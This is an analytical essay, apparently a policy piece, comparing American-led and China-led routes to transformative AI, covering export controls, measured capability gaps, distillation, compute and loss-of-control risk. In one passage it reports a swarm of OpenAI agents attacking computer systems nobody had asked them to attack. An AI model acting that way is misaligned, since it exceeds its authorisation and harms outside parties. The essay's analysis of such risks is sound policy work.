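# Would AI be safer or better governed if the United States, and not China, reached transformative AI first?

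## What a China-led or American-led route would mean

Transformative AI is AI that could change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doing most of the work of top experts. Companies in the United States and China are closer to building it than those anywhere else. Many American officials and AI executives believe that whichever country builds it first will determine how safe it is and whose interests it serves, and they want the United States to be first. Critics reply that a race is dangerous whoever wins, that China may not be racing, or that a Chinese lead would be no worse than an American one.

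A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models using computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. The capability gap is how far one country's best models trail the other's, which analysts usually measure in months. Developers can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

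Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop it. Both become more pressing with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. This process might lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

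### The developers and their governments

The main American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are private companies. On September 29, 2026, their leaders and the head of the chip designer Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that promises internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. (The title reflects an order issued that day directing federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence.") The government also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

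Relations between the US government and American AI companies are not always friendly. The Miami Herald reported that in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain, under an authority it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court and won an order against a ban on government use of its technology. A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised the company's Mythos model, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

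China has large established platforms with their own frontier models (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance) and five younger challengers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu, also called Z.ai. All of them answer to the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the government it directs. State ownership among the challengers is uneven and sometimes hard to see. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which appears on the direct share register. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6% of its Chinese company in August 2026. A state AI fund held 0.28%, the only outside stake that carried a vote. The fund had at one point planned to lead DeepSeek's June financing and ended up investing about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup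 after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. State money has since grown. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, from November, lists the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

Shareholdings are a poor measure of influence in China. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how Party leaders invited AI founders to high-level meetings after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2026) finds that local governments bring AI firms into line with Beijing's aims mostly by offering them money, so the usual picture of command from above is also too simple.

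### Three meanings of "China-led"

People who warn of a Chinese lead may mean any of three situations. A Chinese developer could be the first to build transformative AI, perhaps by only a few weeks. China could hold a lead for years, long enough to turn it into military and economic power. Or most of the world could use Chinese models, even if the best models were American.

Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese models have the Party's information controls built in and carry them wherever in the world people adopt the models. That could happen even if China does not lead at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also treats compute, models and applications separately, and argues that China's best chance is in applications, such as robots and factories.

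Whether reaching transformative AI first would produce a lasting lead depends on how much power a small head start confers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that no rival could resist its holder. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the argument for racing rests on the unstated assumption that such an advantage is possible. If it is not, a developer could reach transformative AI first and soon lose its lead.

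Unless stated otherwise, "China-led" below means that a Chinese developer reaches transformative AI first, and "American-led" means that an American developer does.

### The case for an American lead and the case against

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues for an American lead because it expects the political system in which the most advanced AI arises to shape the rules for its use. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, but powerful AI could remove that need, and it could give an army new abilities within weeks. Anthropic also argues that safety suffers when Chinese models are close behind American ones, because companies in both countries feel pressure to release products before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. The company considers model intelligence the most important front of the competition, ahead of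 domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation, and that a lead of that size would give Washington more influence over safety in China. It also wants Washington to promote American AI abroad. In the paper's bad scenario, Washington does too little, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference through faster adoption and cheap exports.

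Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions about two weeks later, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is that a lead of a few months at the frontier may matter little, since electricity took decades to change armies and did so mostly through communication, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He considers the choice between democratic and authoritarian AI a false one because the two countries' industries are so entangled. For example, the American start-up Perplexity offers subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, because the tighter chip controls needed to secure it would undermine cooperation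 with Beijing.

Ding is more persuasive on how technology spreads than on when transformative AI will arrive. He jokes that it is always two years away, and Anthropic's predicted date had indeed slipped from 2026–2027 to 2028. But four months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei is hardly neutral, but if he is right, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI. Ding answers that organisations still have to change how they work to use the new tools. He cites an OpenAI team of three engineers that for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI-written code.

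### From Aschenbrenner to Bessent

The argument for an American lead took much of its present form in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American advantage in the Gulf War, when a coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thought such a lead might let a country disable a rival's nuclear weapons. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot police would not rebel. A lead would also allow time for safety work, in his view, since a country two years ahead could spend six months making sure its systems were safe, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare.

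Amodei (2025) tied the argument to chips, co-writing a Wall Street Journal article in January 2025 that called for strong export controls. After DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered even more. That December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

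In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). In an essay on pacing published within days, Amodei agreed with Bessent about the danger but wanted American companies to slow down, though by no more than the length of their lead. Bessent wanted no pause because "China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). President Trump sided with Bessent, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

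So the same premise supports either slowing down or refusing to, depending on how large a lead is enough. Nobody seems to know how large that is, and in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer.

### Commercial interests

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants to cut. It also turns away some business. Amodei said in a company statement that it was the only frontier developer to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to course notes from Aalborg University. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes a suspicion that Amodei's pacing essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, but sets it aside.

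American companies do not all want the same policy, though. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that business and political leaders agree the United States must win the race but disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips. Nvidia makes money from such sales, while a developer like Anthropic benefits when its Chinese rivals don't have the chips.

The opponents have interests too. Ding's case for slow diffusion is the thesis of his book. He also complains that many of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic now work there or hope to. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Chinese developers would benefit directly from looser chip controls, and Beijing would benefit if the world grew used to Chinese models.

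### A way to compare the two routes

Suppose the future is worth 1 if transformative AI goes as well as it can. Let p be the chance that people lose control of the AI, and count that outcome as the loss of everything. If the leader does keep control, which has probability 1 − p, it may still use its power badly, for instance to entrench a dictatorship. Let b be the share of the future's value lost in that way. The expected loss is then

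p + (1 − p)b

The table works through two cases. Every number for p and b in it is invented.

| Case | Leader | p | b | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28 |
| A | China | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.36 |
| B | United States | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46 |
| B | China | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40 |

In case A, the Chinese developer is slightly less likely than the American one to lose control of its AI, but the difference is too small to make up for what China's government then does, so the American-led route is better. In case B, the American developer is twice as likely as the Chinese one to lose control, which makes the China-led route better.

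The value that survives is (1 − p)(1 − b), where p is the chance of losing control and b is the share of value lost even if control holds. When control holds, the American leader preserves 0.90 of the value and the Chinese leader 0.75. The Chinese route therefore comes out ahead only if China's chance of keeping control is more than 1.2 times America's (0.90/0.75). If the American p is below about 0.17, the Chinese route comes out behind even if China is certain to keep control.

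Much of the disagreement about who should lead is disagreement about p. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country with superintelligence to control it and overpower everyone else. For them p is low, and the importance of who leads depends almost entirely on b. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control whoever builds it. For them p is close to 1, so b hardly matters, and the leader's nationality matters only if it changes p. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without bringing extinction or unbeatable weapons, which makes coming first less of an advantage.

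*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obey. That is not quite fair, since the passage does mention alignment. But "carefully preventing" is an odd phrase in an essay written partly because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident is a reason to think the risk of American companies losing control of AI is not small, but it is not evidence that the risk is larger or smaller in China.

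The formula leaves things out. War between the two countries is missing, and so is the runner-up, whose own AI may arrive months later and escape control in its turn. The size of b also depends on who is counting. The person who asked *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* was a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a foreigner under each. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.)

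### Swapping the leader or predicting a Chinese lead

Cases A and B differ only in which country leads. The year, the capability gap and the state of safety research are the same in both. Comparing them isolates the effect of the developer's country. It does not show what to expect if a Chinese developer came first, because whatever put that developer ahead could also affect the outcome. Similarly, a hospital that takes the sickest patients may have the highest death rate and still be the best place for any one of them.

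Chinese developers are currently behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six or seven months, and at about twice that if Chinese developers could not follow American work. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Following can narrow the gap, but it does not put the follower ahead. If China did take the lead, the gap would therefore probably be narrow, and weaker export controls, stolen models or an American slowdown would probably have come first.

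Each of those would affect p whatever the leader's nationality. A narrow gap probably raises p because neither side feels able to wait, but that would also be true if the Americans were just ahead. Aschenbrenner imagined China stealing the trained parameters of an American model that could do AI research, then racing on with less caution. China would then be running an American-trained system, with whatever misalignment its makers had left in it. An American slowdown might lower p if the companies used the time for safety research and published the results. ChinaTalk doubts that America would lose its lead by slowing down, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

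Anthropic's two scenarios mostly compare a wide American lead with a narrow one, rather than an American lead with a Chinese one. They also differ in chip policy and distillation. The paper's introduction says China might overtake America, but in the detailed version of the bad scenario, American models are still a few months ahead.

Governments are more likely to face a choice about the size of an American lead than about which country leads. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* observed that hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. The more usual choice is between the United States reaching AGI 6 to 12 months before China and reaching it 3 to 6 months before. Judging that China would make the worse leader does not settle that choice, because it also depends on what American developers would do with the extra months.

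## Which country's developers are likely to get there first

American developers have been ahead for years, but estimates of their lead in 2026 ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. The estimates differ partly because the lead changed during the year and partly because evaluators measured different things.

### The measured gap in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose trained parameters are kept private, and found that the open-weight models trailed by an average of four months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a reasonable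 proxy for the gap between the countries, though it leaves out China's closed models.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, reached a similar figure by another method. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By that measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

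CAISI's estimates of the lag are longer. The agency downloads a Chinese model, runs it on its own servers and gives it the same tasks as American models. It then uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is, to find the American model of equal ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months.

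Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for a public test more easily than for a private one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes many companies buying training data for benchmarks they are behind on, and treats this as normal industry practice.

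The gap seemed almost to vanish in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat both at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", where he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi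 K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI then found it well behind at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to use one to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed K3 to ninth place in Artificial Analysis' ranking.

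Hacking ability is over-represented in the evidence because it is easy to test and governments care about it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI testing body, UK AISI, estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. That result concerns only cybersecurity, though Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes it as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

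Two results from the autumn on how far Chinese models trail American ones are hard to reconcile. On October 5, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the top Chinese models were only 3% behind on LiveBench, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on that benchmark and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Stanford's AI Index had reported a similar gap, 2.7%, in March. But in November, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47.

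The American lead on Artificial Analysis' index grew from 3 points in August to 18 in November, partly because the firm changed its tests. Chinese developers did not fall six times further behind in three months. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Those scores came from version 4.1.1 of the index, as Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* records. After the firm revised the index in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, ten points below Opus 5's August score. New American models also widened the gap, but nobody can tell from the headline scores how much of it came from the models and how much from the tests.

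### Why points and months can disagree

The gap in months is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. It depends on how fast the leader has been improving. In this invented example, the leader gains one point a month until the first June, two points a month until December, and half a point a month after that.

| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | When the leader had the follower's score | Gap in months |
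|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50 | 44 | 6 | Previous December | 6 |
| December | 62 | 54 | 8 | August | 4 |
| Next June | 65 | 60 | 5 | November | 7 |

Between June and December the follower loses ground in points but gains it in months. Over the next half-year the reverse happens.

A leader's score may flatten because its research has slowed, or only because the test has few hard questions left. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so even a far better model than GPT-5.5 could not have widened the gap. The same effect may partly explain Bloomberg's 3% figure.

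Epoch AI's results for 2026 resemble the December row. Open-weight models were eight points behind the frontier on average. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take about seven months. But the measured lag was four months, so the frontier was probably rising much faster than usual, at roughly 24 points a year. The lag in months is more useful for judging who will get there first, while the gap in points is a better guide to what the follower's model can't yet do.

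### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, though CAISI was able to test it. On ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome's flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The American lead was therefore 36 points, but it would have looked like about 20 without Mythos Preview. On PortBench, leaving out Mythos Preview would have made little difference, since it scored only two points more than GPT-5.5.

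Chinese developers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the model's hacking ability. So the hidden part of the gap could favour either country, and neither country's developers fully disclose what models they have. Unreleased models matter because a developer can use them to build their successors long before outsiders rank them.

### Chips and the machines that make them

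The two countries differ more in compute than in anything else. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington first tightened its restrictions, a condition people often omit when they cite the figure.

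The Huawei figure leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips already in Chinese hands. On the American side, it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The chips' specifications allow a rough check. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei made one of these chips for every Rubin, it would produce 4% to 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. To produce 2% as much, it would have to make a third to a half as many chips as Nvidia. That is believable, though both companies also make other chips, and the check does not show how many Huawei can actually produce.

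Epoch AI's data on individual models offer another test. The group estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train each one.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations (trillion trillion) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

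Alibaba's model used about a quarter of GPT-5's compute and 3% of Grok 4's, so the American models used roughly 4 and 33 times as much. An elevenfold national advantage in compute falls within that range, but Epoch labels every estimate in the table except Kimi's as speculative, and a single training run uses only part of a country's supply.

The index scores in the last column are a problem for Anthropic's argument. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and used less than a hundredth of the training compute, yet it scored only about two points lower, and the margins of error overlap. Anthropic writes that talent, data and better algorithms are "irrelevant" if compute is insufficient, but a developer content to follow a few months behind seems to have needed relatively little compute.

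China has difficulty making better chips at home because export controls also cover chipmaking machines. Chinese chipmakers can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits, so they rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The controls on these older machines and their servicing have gaps that Anthropic wants the US government to close.

China's other shortage is memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly enough that it doesn't sit idle. China cannot yet make this memory at scale. The Ascend 950DT has half as much memory as Nvidia's Rubin and moves data in and out of it at about a fifth of the speed.

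### How Chinese developers get American chips

Some of China's supply of American AI chips is legal. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, though Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

Chinese developers also get advanced chips through smuggling. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic also points to US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on American chips banned from sale to China.

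Renting banned chips was easier than smuggling them, because American export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. A Chinese company could therefore train a model over the internet on chips in someone else's data centre. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region have spare capacity and that Z.ai has delayed its release schedule because it has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. It is too early to know how much the new rules will set back Chinese developers, but the delays support what Chinese executives have said. One executive at a large cloud company used the words "huge,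 really huge" to describe the effect of receiving controlled American chips.

Washington has loosened export controls on one good chip and tightened them on better ones, so a compute estimate made early in 2026 may already be out of date on both counts.

### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a developer needs the model's answers to a very large number of questions, preferably with the reasoning behind them. American companies don't offer their models in China, and Anthropic says Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to get access.

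On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, in the words of The Korea Times. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

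The accusers are the companies that lost out and their government, so their account needs support from other sources. Anthropic cites two. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" that the country's developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that lets them avoid building their own supply of training data.

It is much less clear how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to about nine as American companies hide their models' reasoning and get better at spotting fake accounts. This estimate comes from a technology news site and doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of scarcer chips. Distillation also doesn't explain all of China's progress. Interconnects attributes much of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2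 to further training of the same underlying model.

Copying a model helps a developer approach its capabilities but does much less to help the developer surpass them. Copying also requires compute, as Anthropic points out, so tighter chip controls would limit it too.

### Talent, electricity, data and money

Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, is sceptical of China's other supposed advantages. For each one, Qian asks whether it would let China pull ahead while American companies slowed down.

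People who are optimistic about China's AI talent point to researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian answers that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have less compute for trying out ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

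That last comparison can support the opposite conclusion, because if a company that small stays within months of the frontier, its people must be very good or copying must be very effective. The American advantage also depends on Chinese-born researchers wanting to stay in the United States, which immigration policy could change. Qian acknowledges the worry but doubts that they would leave fast enough to matter during a pause.

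China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it generates less per person, and its industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. More importantly, Chinese developers are short of chips rather than power. Cheap electricity lets them run inefficient chips at an acceptable cost, but it doesn't help a developer that can't get enough chips. China's electricity supply would matter more if its developers could get enough chips, or if American data centres ran short of power.

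China's surveillance system and enormous internet population may give its developers less of an advantage in data than is usually argued. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of general text, and both countries draw on much the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. The big Chinese platforms keep their content closed to outsiders and have little reason to share it with each other. In post-training, the model is trained on particular tasks, which requires specialised exercises rather than bulk text, and the Chinese industry that makes these exercises is young. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. If that is right, a large stock of raw data is becoming less useful each year.

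American developers have a large financial advantage. CAISI reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, though its revenue had doubled every year since 2022 and investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations in the trillions. Robert Lea, who wrote Bloomberg Intelligence's report, thinks China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, with more than 1,100 language models in a price war. Popular models do not necessarily bring in much revenue. Chinese developers built seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, but closed models had taken 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025.

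China's party-state can keep unprofitable companies in business, and it has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But this spending can give China a lead only if someone is willing and allowed to sell Chinese developers the chips they need.

### What happens when AI builds AI

With recursive self-improvement, compute could matter more than it has so far. Researchers use compute to run experiments, and some experiments lead to better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Human researchers now limit how many ideas a company can test. If AI systems can do the research, a company with more chips can run more of them, as well as more experiments. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to turn into an advantage in algorithms, and then into a durable lead.

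Suppose an American developer reaches the point where AI doubles the speed of its research, and a Chinese developer reaches the same point six months later. In those six months, the American developer makes as much progress as it used to make in twelve. The Chinese developer, now also working at double speed, then makes the same progress in six months. The gap in capability has therefore doubled while the gap in time is still six months.

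The lag grows only if AI speeds up research less in China than in the United States. If scarce chips limit the Chinese speed-up to one and a half times, the Chinese developer needs eight months to cover what the American developer covered in six, and the lag grows to eight months. After the next stretch of the same length, it is ten months. The case for a runaway American lead therefore depends on compute continuing to limit research after AI takes it over. With an American compute advantage of around ten to one, that seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

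Several things could keep the American lead from compounding. Chinese developers can share in the speed-up by using American models for their own research, as Anthropic says they already do. Stolen parameters or leaked methods would have a similar but larger effect. Progress could also run into limits that extra chips do not remove, such as experiments that take months regardless of the number of researchers. Or American companies could decide not to use their best models for research right away, in which case they would still have a lead but it would stop compounding.

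### How China could take the lead

Most of the routes to a Chinese lead that people worry about are better at closing the gap than at reversing it.

Looser export controls are the easiest change to imagine because Washington could make it with one decision. The executives' remarks suggest that it would help Chinese developers quickly. But American companies would also keep buying chips, and they have more money to spend. China does not overtake the United States even in Anthropic's bad scenario.

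Better domestic chips would give China an advantage that Washington could not take away. Lea argues that Chinese researchers' skill at tuning models for local hardware already casts doubt on how useful export controls are. But Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have not caught up, and Huawei's output is projected to fall relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia is growing faster. Developing domestic chips is probably too slow a route for China if transformative AI is two years away, but it may be the most important one if transformative AI is ten years away.

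Theft would be a faster way to catch up. A model's trained parameters are a computer file, and Kimi K3's take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied the best American model would erase the gap in a day. But Mozilla's recommended set-up for running K3 has at least 64 specialised chips, and a country with a tenth of the compute could run far fewer copies of a stolen model and would improve it more slowly. Theft would be most likely to give a Chinese developer the lead if the model was already close to transformative.

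A method that needs much less compute would remove China's main handicap. DeepSeek's R1 made people take the possibility seriously, and the small training runs in Epoch's data suggest that Chinese developers have become good at using less compute. Anthropic replies that finding new algorithms also takes a lot of compute. Once American companies learned of the method, they could apply it with more chips, so a lasting Chinese lead would require either secrecy or a method that gained little from extra compute.

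An American slowdown would put China ahead only if it outlasted the gap, included every leading American company and left Chinese developers moving at nearly their old speed. ChinaTalk's cyclist comparison gives reason to doubt the last condition, since followers slow down when they have no one to follow. But evaluators disagree about the size of the gap, which makes a slowdown riskier than it looks. A six-month pause based on a six-month estimate would be too long if the gap was really four months. Unreleased American models might make the real gap larger than estimated, though unreleased Chinese models might offset that.

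China could lead in the industrial use of AI even if it does not develop transformative AI first. Beijing's "AI+" programme pushes companies and government offices to adopt AI, which could bring gains in factories, robots and military strength. Wider adoption would help a Chinese developer reach transformative AI first only indirectly, through revenue and practical experience, and probably over years.

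### Who is likely to be first

Experts disagree even about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Lea thinks China's progress casts doubt on whether the United States can stay ahead in the long term, and Fedasiuk said in July that China had caught up. Qian thinks China is nowhere near catching up in general ability and that American anxiety makes the threat look larger. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen.

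Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued from September 2026, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about eleven months, around the summer of 2027. This is a weak basis for prediction, because a small error in either rate would move the date a long way and followers often improve more slowly once they have no one left to copy. Mozilla's data also predates the tighter rules on rented chips.

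The record so far and China's shortage of chips suggest that if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, an American developer will very probably build it first, perhaps with a Chinese one less than a year behind. A Chinese developer could still get there first by stealing a model at the right moment, or if the Americans misjudged a pause. The forecast becomes much less certain if the technology takes until the mid-2030s, because by then China may be able to make the chips and memory it now has to buy, rent or smuggle.

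## How the size of the lead affects the care taken

Many people who want a larger American lead argue that it would let American developers slow down and work on safety. A lead does in theory make the leader more careful, but American companies have so far used little of their lead for this purpose.

### A model of the race

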